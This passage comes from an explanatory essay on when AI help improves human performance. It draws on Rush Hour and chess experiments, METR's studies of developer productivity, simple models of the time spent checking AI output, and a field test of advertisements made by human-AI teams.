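In games of 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes, additional thinking helped players about half as much as losing the time hurt them. Howard roughly estimates that players in these games thought about 40% too long. The result for five-minute games could be due to chance, given how many comparisons he made, but the results for the two shorter games are very unlikely to be. The mistake was concentrated among weaker players and people who were already short of time. For the weakest fifth of players in the fastest games, losing the time hurt three to six times as much as more thinking helped. Howard couldn't detect any mistake among the strongest players.

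Many people in Howard's data used their time badly, even though they played often enough to appear in games with several time limits and cared enough to have their games analysed. This makes it more plausible that Rush Hour players, who had played only a few puzzles under unfamiliar prices, misjudged their budgets.

However, the chess players relied on their own thinking for too long. A Rush Hour player with the same habit would buy help too late or too rarely, whereas Luo and colleagues suspect that people bought too much. The same person could make both mistakes, struggling for too long before pressing the button and then asking for more moves than necessary. Chess players on Lichess can't buy moves, so we can't tell from Howard's data which mistake mattered more in Rush Hour.

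Howard also found a case in which worse moves probably led to better results. In one-minute games, Lichess beeps and turns the clock red when a player has 10 seconds left. Players then move faster, and their mistakes grow by about a third of a pawn. They had been thinking for too long, so Howard argues that the time they save is worth more than the quality they lose, although he can't rule out that some people speed up too much. Luo and colleagues recommend that designers of costly AI assistants show users how much they are spending and what they are getting for it. Players' response to the beep suggests that even a simple signal can change how people use a limited budget.

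### Other reasons why the results may not have improved

Bad allocation is only one possible explanation, and the experiment wasn't designed to test it. The researchers mainly wanted to compare the button with the timer, and they chose their sample size to detect a large difference between two groups (f = 0.45, or 0.9 standard deviations for two equal groups). The average gains from AI in the two large reviews were smaller, at 0.53 and 0.64. A simple comparison between two groups of 22 would detect gains of that size only about 40% to 55% of the time. Having five puzzles per person and a measure of each person's skill improves the odds somewhat, but the experiment could still easily have missed a gain in progress that a player would care about.

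So many players also solved the puzzles completely that the researchers' first statistical model for progress failed and they had to use another. AI help can't raise a player's maximum progress on a puzzle they would have solved anyway. This may explain part of the result for progress, but not the result for money. A player who solves an easy puzzle sooner because of the AI should finish with more money, and the groups with AI did not.

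The prices are probably more important. If the fee were 2 cents instead of 5, an AI move would cost 2.5 to 3 cents, and the AI could solve the 55-move puzzle alone for at most $1.65. Nearly any player who got stuck would benefit from using it at that price, but hardly anyone would at 20 cents a move. Luo and colleagues adjusted the budget after pilot tests to make the game fair but challenging, and they may have ended up near the price at which help makes little difference.

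The result for budget efficiency fits this explanation. The AI produces about 17 to 18 effective moves per dollar when it starts from the player's best position. If people working alone achieved roughly the same, no mixture of human and AI moves would have changed the average much. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their cost structure may have contributed to the result. The experiment tested only one price, and a cheaper assistant of the same quality could well have improved the outcome.

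Several participants complained that the AI was slow, but this added little to its cost. Running time accounts for at most 1 cent of the 6 cents each move costs. An AI that moved instantly would lower the break-even pace to 5 seconds and the cost of the 55-move puzzle to $2.75, so it could just about solve that puzzle within the budget. The difference on the other puzzles would be small.

The lack of explanations may have been a bigger problem. Five people in the button group and three in the timer group said some of the AI's moves looked random or pointless, even though every move lay on a shortest route. One suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose. Others wanted it to say what it was trying to do so they could carry on from there.

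Research on how people solve these puzzles suggests why they might struggle to take over. In *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems*, Olieslagers, Bnaya and colleagues (2024) analysed almost 47,000 positions from 42 Rush Hour players. They propose that people start from the goal and work backwards. For example, the red car has to get out, but a truck is in the way. The truck has to move down, but another car is blocking it, and so on until the player finds a car that can move now. Most of the players' moves belonged to such a chain.

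The AI in Luo and colleagues' experiment moved the cars without showing any such chain. A player who got six moves from it saw a rearranged board and had to work out which obstacle those moves were meant to clear. In the button group, no car moved for an average of 4.7 seconds before the AI's help and 4.4 seconds after it. In the timer group, these pauses averaged 7.3 and 5.3 seconds. If a request brings six moves and the player pauses for nine seconds around it, the pauses add 1.5 cents to the price of each move. Players would have spent some of that time thinking anyway, and without a version of the AI that explained its moves, we can't tell how much time an explanation would have saved.

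## The time spent asking, waiting and checking

The Rush Hour program charged for each move, but most AI help has no such charge. A programmer whose employer already pays for a coding assistant instead spends time on each request, explaining what they want, waiting for the answer and checking whether it is right. Ordinary assistants also produce work that the person has to throw away, whereas the Rush Hour program never played a bad move.

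### When help saves time

Suppose a task takes a person time T unaided. Asking and waiting take a, checking takes v, and the output is usable with probability p. If it isn't usable, the person does the task from scratch. The average time with help is

a + v + (1 − p)T

which is shorter than T only if

a + v < pT

With T = 30 minutes, a = 5, v = 10 and p = 0.5, both sides equal 15 minutes and help breaks even. Half the time the person finishes in 15 minutes, and half the time they need 45. The table changes one of these numbers in each of the three rows after the original example, and both p and v in the last row:

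| Case | Average time with help | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 30 minutes | 0 |
| Output usable 80% of the time | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Checking takes 4 minutes | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Person needs only 15 minutes unaided | 22.5 minutes | −7.5 minutes |
| Output always usable, but checking takes 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 0 |

The fourth row shows an expert using the same assistant. Experts have less time to save, so a tool that breaks even for others can slow them down when asking and checking take just as long. In the last row, the AI never makes a mistake but still saves no time, because the person can't know that without checking.

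The model's time estimate is too high in one respect, because people can often repair a bad answer. If repairs take 10 minutes in the original example, the average falls from 30 minutes to 20. Waiting also wastes no time if the person has something else useful to do. However, checking catches every mistake in the model, whereas people who have help may check less carefully than they should.

### The 2025 trial with software developers

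The best-known measurement of the time spent asking, waiting and checking comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

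Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal odds. This gave 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging about two hours each. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

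Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before starting, the developers had forecast that it would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers were quite good at predicting which tasks would take long (forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6), so their mistake was specific to the effect of AI.

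The researchers labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and sitting idle. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took 9% of the time and waiting took 4%. If those shares hold for a task that takes 100 minutes unaided and 119 with AI, reviewing and waiting take about 15 minutes. Writing prompts takes additional time, and the time saved on coding and looking things up didn't make up for all of this.

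Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. If we take 0.44 as a generous value for p, the AI saved time only if asking, waiting and checking took less than 44% of the time the developer would have needed to write the same code. That is hard when the developer knows the project well. Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on tasks the developers were more familiar with, consistent with the fourth row of the table, although they warn that their comparisons between subsets of tasks are only suggestive.

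The developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. Someone who judged a, v and p correctly would have used it only where it saved time, and so been no slower on average. Over-optimism is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, and Becker and colleagues list it among the five factors that probably contributed. Some developers may also have knowingly given up speed for comfort, since several said that working with AI took less effort. A few said they used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, but those who reported normal use were slowed down about as much.

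The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers, and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%. The trial also provides little evidence about people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues expected that they might well gain.

### What METR has found since

The 19% figure is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the 10 developers returning from the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers needed 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result is statistically significant by itself.

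METR doesn't trust these numbers much, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part for that reason, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made refusals more common.

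Both kinds of refusal remove cases where people expect a large gain, so the measured saving is probably too low. An outside reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% over all tasks but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. If the withheld tasks resembled the second group, including them would have raised the average.

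The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he left out tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. He also left out large, open-ended new work, where he thought AI might have helped more.

The newer tools also made time harder to measure. Early assistants suggested code while the developer watched, whereas coding agents can work alone for a long time. Developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. Working this way lowers *a* in the model, which is good for the developer, but it leaves the researcher with no clear record of how long either task took.

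In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, no longer includes people working without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

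Unless Opus 4.6 was slowing people down, people with Fable 5 were at least 1.8 times as fast as they would have been alone. But this is only one task, and it is unusually easy to check, since a person can run the program and see how long it takes. The developers in the 2025 trial had to follow strict rules about style, documentation and testing, many of which a program can't check for them. In a March 2026 research note from METR, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Using the benchmark score as p would therefore overestimate p by a factor of about two.

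People estimate much larger gains from AI than experiments have measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, in the middle of the period when METR's trial had measured a slowdown. Both results could be true, since the survey and the trial covered mostly different people doing different work, but the developers in the trial had overestimated their speedup by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

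There is also evidence about whole companies. Between August and October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was improving its models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated the pace at roughly twice what it had been, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate would be hard to explain if AI still slowed its users down, though it doesn't measure how long any particular task takes.

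### Checking only the doubtful answers

So far the person has checked everything, but if they knew which answers to trust, they could accept those immediately and spend their time on the rest. For this reason, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that a less accurate system can make a better team.

In their model, the AI gives an answer together with its confidence. The person either accepts the answer at no cost or ignores it and solves the case alone, which costs λ in effort. A correct decision earns 1 and a mistake costs β:

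| | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the AI's answer | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

If the AI is right with probability c, accepting is worth c − (1 − c)β on average. If the person is right with probability q, solving is worth q − (1 − q)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

c ≥ q − λ / (1 + β)

For example, a person who never makes mistakes (q = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, should accept any answer that is at least 75% likely to be right. They would knowingly let some errors through, because avoiding them takes more effort than it is worth. If the penalty for a mistake (β) is 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 92%.

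Below the threshold the AI's accuracy is worthless to the team, because the person redoes those cases anyway. An AI designer can therefore give up accuracy there in exchange for more answers that are safe to accept. Here is an invented example with 100 cases, the same perfect person and two AIs whose stated confidence is accurate:

| | AI 1 | AI 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases where it is 95% confident | 40 | 60 |
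| Remaining cases | 60, at 70% | 40, at 50% |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 80% | 77% |
| Cases the person has to solve | 60 | 40 |
| Accuracy of team | 98% | 97% |
| Team's score after effort | 66 | 74 |

AI 2 is less accurate than AI 1, and so is its team. That team still scores higher because the person solves 20 fewer cases. AI 1 would be the better choice for someone who cared only about accuracy or had no other use for the time.

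The argument is sound given its assumptions, but Bansal and colleagues had trouble using it to build better systems. They trained simple models on two artificial datasets and four real ones (two on credit risk, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital). They trained each model once for accuracy and once for expected team utility, which scores an accepted answer by the confidence the AI gave the correct answer. On the hospital data, training a linear model for utility instead of accuracy lowered its accuracy slightly, from 88.1% to 87.7%, and raised its expected utility from 0.69 to 0.76.

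However, when decisions were counted only as right or wrong, the score on the hospital data fell from 0.80 to 0.765. It fell on all four real datasets, for both types of model tested, and rose clearly only on an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea. On one of the credit datasets, the retrained model had low confidence in every case, which leaves every decision to the person. An exhaustive search on simplified data found models with better right-or-wrong scores, but the gains on real data were tiny.

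No people took part in these experiments. The simulated user always knew the penalties for mistakes and for time spent, believed the AI's stated confidence and followed the threshold exactly. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting confident answers without thought could be dangerous where an AI fails in unexpected ways. The experiments give good reason not to choose an AI by accuracy alone, but they don't show that training an AI for teamwork improves the decisions of real teams.

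### How much of the job the AI helps with

Even when help saves time on a task, the task may be a small part of the job. If AI halves the time needed for 30% of a job, the saving is 15% of the whole. In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the job takes

1 − s + s/k

of its original time. With s = 0.3 and k = 2 that is 0.85. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 70% of the original time. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

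Time spent asking, waiting and checking reduces the time an assistant saves. On each assisted task, the average fraction of time saved is p − (a + v)/T, where p is the chance of a usable result, a is the time spent asking and waiting, v is the time spent checking, and T is the time the task takes without help. Multiplying this by s, the share of the work that is assisted, gives the fraction saved on the whole job. For example, an assistant that halves the average time on a 30-minute task might need 2 minutes for asking and waiting, 4 minutes for checking and a 70% chance of producing something usable. Even this fairly good assistant saves only 15% of the total time if it helps with 30% of the work.

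But AI also changes what work people do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four changes to a program. If AI doubles their speed on the changes, the same work takes six hours instead of eight. If they still spend four hours on each task, they produce four documents and eight changes, which would have taken 12 hours without AI. They are 33% more productive measured by the old mix of work and 50% measured by the new one. Under METR's assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two.

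The two measures can be much further apart. If a change once took five hours and now takes one, METR's figures are 67% for the old tasks, 200% for the new ones and 124% for value. Some of the new work may be worth very little, such as an elaborate chart that the engineer makes only because it now takes little time. This may be why workers in METR's survey reported a larger gain in speed than in value. In an analysis of its staff's sessions with coding agents, METR (2026) also treats the time saved on assisted tasks as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

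Researchers disagree about how far extra work of one kind can make up for a lack of another. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumes that coding used to take half of their time. If extra code could not replace any of their other work, their total output could at most double, and they would have no use for eight times as much code. He infers that extra code partly substitutes for other work, and estimates that coding agents have made the contributors about 2.5 times as productive.

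Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the estimate depends on whether the new code is as useful as the old. Kwa acknowledges that AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and that people may produce barely useful programs or write code because it has become fun. Studies that count finished products avoid this problem, and they find smaller gains. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of completed tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase above 12%.

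Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Programmers who measure only their own time would miss this extra review time, which the firm also pays for. The data are still compatible with a 10% gain in finished work. They end in March 2026, and better agents may have made reviewing easier since then.

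Another study found a clear increase in finished software, but again it was much smaller than the increase in code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't increase to match.

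## How much one better step changes the final result

The calculations so far have mostly been about time, and time savings on separate tasks add together. If an assistant saves ten minutes on one task, the whole job is ten minutes shorter, whatever happens in the other tasks. Improvements in quality often don't add together this way. A program with nine correct functions and one faulty one may not run at all, and in that case improving one of the nine gains nothing until someone fixes the tenth.

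### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task has n steps, the person fails the task if any step fails, and the steps fail independently. If step 1 succeeds with probability p₁, step 2 with p₂ and so on, then

chance of completing the task = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here is what happens to a ten-step task when an AI makes three of the steps perfect:

| Steps | Chance that all ten succeed |
| --- | --- |
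| All ten at 90% | 35% |
| Three perfect, seven at 90% | 48% |
| Three perfect, seven at 86% | 35% |
| Three perfect, seven at 93% | 60% |

In the third row, the person becomes slightly worse at the steps they still do alone, perhaps because they relax once they have help, and this cancels the whole benefit. Looking only at the three assisted steps would show all the mistakes disappearing, even though the results of the finished tasks had not changed.

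The last row shows the opposite possibility, in which the worker gets better at the unassisted steps. Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a worker has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends that time on the remaining ones and does them better. If that raises the seven unassisted steps from 90% to 93%, the final result improves almost as much as it did when the other three steps became perfect.

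It also matters which steps the AI improves. Raising the success rate of one step from p to p′ multiplies the chance of completing the task by p′/p. If people succeed 99% of the time on each of nine steps and 40% of the time on a tenth, they complete the whole task 37% of the time. An AI that makes three of the easy steps perfect raises the completion rate to 38%, while one that raises the hard step to 60% brings it to 55%. An assistant that is excellent at what people already do well can therefore have high local precision and almost no effect on the outcome.

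This arithmetic understates the success rate of most real work, because people can often notice a failure and try again. If they catch every failed step in the ten-step task and can retry it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 90%. Making three steps perfect would then add only 3 percentage points. The chain better describes work where mistakes are hard to see or undo.

Steps can also depend on each other through the cost of checking. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as an ordered series of steps. When the AI does a single step, a person has to check the output. When it does several consecutive steps, the person checks only the last one. In an invented example, three consecutive steps take a person 10 minutes each, a check takes 8 minutes however many steps it covers, and the AI starts over if the check finds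 a mistake:

| AI's success rate per step | Average time if AI does one step (10 minutes by hand) | Average time if AI does all three (30 minutes by hand) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 13.3 minutes | 37.0 minutes |
| 70% | 11.4 minutes | 23.3 minutes |
| 90% | 8.9 minutes | 11.0 minutes |

At 70%, it is worth giving the AI all three of these steps, but not any one of them alone. Improving the AI may save no time at first and then save a lot. An improvement from 40% to 60% would save nothing, because at 60% people are still better off doing everything themselves, but an improvement from 60% to 90% saves 19 minutes out of 30.

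Demirer and colleagues combined data on what people use Claude for with descriptions of business processes. They found that people more often give a step to AI when AI also does the neighbouring steps, as their model predicts, but they didn't measure whether firms gain time this way. The pattern held when they compared similar steps in different workflows.

### Why the best move can be wrong for the person who plays on

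If the other steps in a chain have fixed chances of success, improving one step can't make the final result worse. But in many tasks, a step also determines which steps come next. A chess engine such as Stockfish picks the move that leads to the best result if both sides play almost perfectly afterwards, but a person who takes its advice for one move has to play the rest of the game without it.

Suppose move A wins by force, but only if the player finds five difficult moves in a row, and any slip loses the game. Move B leads to a quiet position that is a draw with perfect play. An engine will recommend A. But a player who finds each difficult move 80% of the time will find all five only 33% of the time. If the same player scores 60% from the quiet position against an equally fallible opponent, B is much better for them. A stronger player who finds each difficult move 97% of the time would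 win 86% of games after A and should play it.

*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that chess engines' evaluations often have limited practical value for human players, who would need to find a precise sequence of best moves to get the predicted result.

The problem is milder in Rush Hour, where players can undo a move, unlike in chess. But a position 14 moves from the end can still be harder for a person than one 20 moves from the end if the 14 moves are less obvious, and Luo and colleagues' AI did not take this into account.

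The same thing can happen when people follow a good plan only some of the time. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) gives a small example that can be read as a doctor choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. The familiar treatment brings a reward of 1 in every later period. The new one brings the same rewards plus a one-off bonus of 0.1, but only if the doctor follows the algorithm's next recommendation too. A doctor who starts the new treatment and then returns to old habits gets −1 in every later period.

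If each period counts half as much as the one before, the familiar treatment is worth 0.50 in total and the algorithm's plan 0.55. The table shows the value of recommending the plan to a doctor who follows each recommendation with a given probability:

| How often the doctor follows a recommendation | Total value |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 0.50 |
| 50% of the time | 0.275 |
| 90% of the time | 0.455 |
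| Always | 0.55 |

The algorithm does harm unless the doctor follows more than 95% of its recommendations, even though all of them are correct. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any level of adherence below 100%, there are problems with an arbitrarily large loss. They chose a tiny bonus and a large penalty to get this result, so it shows that perfect advice can make people worse off, but not how often it does. They also give an example in which partial adherence beats both the algorithm and the doctor, which can happen only if the algorithm's plan was not the best one.

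### Advice that allows for the person's own later play

An assistant could avoid the problem by predicting how the person will play on. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, built one for chess. Their method needs three definitions, in which a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

- The human policy, π(a | s), is the probability that a player of a given strength chooses move a in position s.
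- The value of a position, V(s), is the average final result from s if the player continues according to that policy.
- The value of a move, Q(s, a), is the average final result if the player makes move a in position s and then continues according to the policy.

Advising move a instead of leaving the player alone changes the expected result by

Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the player gets help only once in the game, the best advice is the move with the highest Q, and the best moment to give it is when this difference is largest. This follows from the definitions, because the player chooses every later move alone. Stockfish ranks moves by a different Q, which assumes near-perfect play afterward. In the invented example above, Stockfish would value move A at 1 and move B at 0.5, while for the weaker player Q is 0.33 for A and 0.6 for B.

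Estimating the human policy and its values is the difficult part. Narayanan and colleagues started with Leela, a strong neural-network chess engine, and trained it further on 256 million positions from human games on Lichess. It learned to predict a person's move and the result of the game, given the players' rating (a measure of playing strength). Ratings ranged from 400, a beginner, to 2800, among the best on the site.

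They first tested the method by simulation. At each of five ratings, they took 100,000 random positions and made one move chosen by their model, by Stockfish or by the human who had played the original game. They then let the model play both sides to the end 64 times. Their model's moves did best at every rating. The lead over Stockfish's moves was just over 2 percentage points at a rating of 800 and about 0.3 points at 2400. Strong players can follow up most of Stockfish's moves, so they gain less from being given easier ones.

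In a second simulation, the assistant could step in many times per game. For 800-rated players, the human-aware moves beat Stockfish's when the assistant made up to half of the moves. For 2400-rated players, they did so only when it made up to about 5% of the moves. With more frequent help, Stockfish's moves did better because Stockfish could then play more of the follow-up moves.

These simulations are partly circular, because the model that chose the moves also played out the games. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recruited 20 players from chess clubs, who played 600 games. Each game started just after one of the three kinds of move had been made for the player. The player then had three minutes, plus two seconds per move, to finish the game against the model.

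| Players' rating | Number of players | Human-aware move compared with Stockfish's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800–1600 | 7 | Better (p < 0.001), by more than 35 points at the lowest level |
| 1600–2000 | 6 | Better (p < 0.001) |
| 2000–2400 | 7 | No detectable difference |

Below 2000, the human-aware moves also beat the moves that people had chosen themselves.

A difference of 35 points from one move is very large, but the researchers used only positions in which the model expected its own move to beat Stockfish's by at least 20 points. In ordinary positions, the expected difference was so small that they would have needed tens of thousands of games to detect it. The trial shows that weaker players do lose games after some of Stockfish's best moves, which the simulation couldn't establish, but it doesn't show that Stockfish usually gives bad advice.

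The exact size of the difference is also uncertain. The seven weakest players played about 70 games with each kind of move, so chance alone could shift the difference by about 17 points either way. The model also predicted an advantage of at least 20 points for the strongest players, but they showed none. It seems to underestimate how well good players can follow up an engine's move.

Nobody in the trial could reject the advice, because the move was already on the board. A real assistant would have to persuade people to play a move that looks natural to them but that an engine would criticise. That might be easier than persuading them to play a strange-looking engine move, but the experiment didn't test whether it would be.

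### Strong partners for weak players

Earlier research examined whether a strong engine can learn to be a better teammate for a weak one. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) set up games between two teams, each with a strong and a weak member. Before every move, a coin flip decided which teammate would make it, and the two couldn't consult each other. The strong member therefore had to leave positions that the weak one could handle.

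The weak member was Maia, an engine that imitates human players. The version they mostly used imitates people in about the bottom fifth on Lichess. One team's strong member was always Leela, at a level well above any human. The other team had one of three engines designed for the partnership, or a second copy of Maia as a comparison:

| Strong member of the other team | Score against the team led by Leela | Score against Leela in normal chess |
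| --- | --- | --- |
| An engine that looks two turns ahead, using models of all the players | 66.5% | 14% |
| Maia with the ability to search ahead | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Leela retrained on games that Leela and Maia played together | 55% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 0% |

A score of 50% would mean the teams were equal. The engine in the second row almost never wins a point against Leela when each plays alone, yet its team beats Leela's. The last row shows that being weak isn't enough to make an engine a good partner. In a second game, where the strong member named a type of piece and Maia chose a move with it, the three specially designed engines scored between 55% and 60%.

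Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. As the strong member of its team, the most successful engine gave up 0.21 points more per move than Leela did, but its weak teammate gave up 0.84 points less than Leela's teammate. The team did better because the weak member's gain in precision was larger than the strong member's loss.

Part of that gap, however, came from the specially designed engines setting traps for the weak player on the other side. The best engine scored 62.5% when the researchers limited it to setting traps and 57% when they limited it to helping its teammate. A doctor or programmer working with an AI has no weak opponent to trap, so the 57% is more relevant to them.

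Partners also have to suit the particular player. The best engine, designed for the weak version of Maia, scored only 53% with a stronger version, and 44% with a weakened Stockfish that plays about as well as the weak Maia but in a different style. It did better with imitations of individual people. Using a general model of players at about the right level, it won significantly more than it lost with 18 of the 23 imitations, though its median score was only 53.3%. All the teammates were programs, so these results are weak evidence of how people would respond to such a partner.

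### What one well-timed move can do

In Narayanan and colleagues' simulation, the better choice of advice was worth at most about 2.5 points on average, even for weak players. A single good move can be worth far more, as a different simulation showed. In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) studied how much a player could gain by secretly using an engine for only a few moves. A weakened Stockfish played White against an equally weak opponent, and a full-strength Stockfish could choose White's move up to a fixed number of times.

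Before each of White's moves, the strong engine estimated White's expected score after the move it would choose itself and after the moves the weak engine was likely to make. It intervened only if the difference reached a set threshold. With one intervention available, the best threshold was about 0.2. With three, the best threshold started lower and rose as the engine used up its interventions.

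| Number of strong moves allowed | Average score, well-timed | Average score, at random moments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

One well-timed move improved the score more than five randomly timed ones, which gave a score of 0.59. A more elaborate timing rule raised the score to 0.71 with one move and 0.82 with two. The same engine supplied both the randomly timed and the well-timed moves, so the difference is entirely due to timing. Most of the weak engine's own moves were good enough that replacing one with a perfect move changed little. The results depended on a few moments when the weak engine was about to make a serious mistake.

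Timing is one reason why Keren found large gains from so little help. Another is that the weak engine was good at keeping an advantage once it had one. Keren compared engines with human players at the same rating of about 1500, a solid club player, by looking at games in which White had reached a given expected score:

| White's expected score | Engine's actual average from move 15 | Human's actual average from move 15 | Engine's actual average from move 30 | Human's actual average from move 30 |
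| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

On average humans scored 0.08 less than engines from equally good positions, and the gap was widest when they were furthest ahead. Keren subtracts the 0.08 from the best one-move result and estimates that a person would score about 0.63 with one strong move. This rough correction doesn't account for the chance that a strong engine's move leads to positions people find unusually difficult, as Narayanan and colleagues found in their selected positions. A weakened Stockfish may also be better than a person at following up the full-strength version's move, since the two are the same program.

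Even so, 0.63 is well above 0.51. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Keren compares help at critical moments with no help, while Narayanan and colleagues compare two kinds of help. Together they suggest that for a person who needs help with only a few steps, choosing the right steps matters more than choosing between a perfect answer and one that is easier to follow up. The kind of answer can also matter a great deal for weak players in sharp positions.

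It would be hard for players to get Keren's timing by themselves. The strong engine compared its own move with the weak engine's likely moves at every turn, whereas a person usually has to decide when to ask. People ask when they feel stuck, as the Rush Hour players did, but someone about to make a blunder in chess often feels perfectly confident. An assistant that waits for questions would miss many of the moments at which one better move decides the game. (In freestyle chess, where people may consult engines on every move, this problem doesn't arise.)

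### When the parts add up

Not every task is a chain. An advertisement has a text and a picture, and a good text can still attract readers when the picture is mediocre. If the parts contribute separately, then roughly

change in result = weight of text × change in text + weight of picture × change in picture

A gain in one part can make up for a loss in another, or a part can improve with little effect on the final result because its weight is small.

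Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested this with real advertisements. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Participants had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a think tank's annual report, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI could chat, edit text, choose pictures and generate new ones, but only people could submit an ad.

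A separate group of 1,168 people rated the 11,024 ads on a seven-point scale. They rated the text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher than the text from pairs of humans, but the pictures 0.14 points lower. The raters said they were about equally likely to click on ads from either kind of team.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of team:

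| Measure | Human-AI ads compared with human-human ads | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of viewers who clicked | 1% lower | 6% lower to 4% higher |
| Cost per click (average $7.53) | $0.12 higher | $0.30 lower to $0.53 higher |
| Time spent reading the report after clicking | No difference | 9% shorter to 9% longer |

The intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, rule out a large gain or loss on any of these measures. A smaller effect, such as a 3% gain in clicks, could easily have gone undetected.

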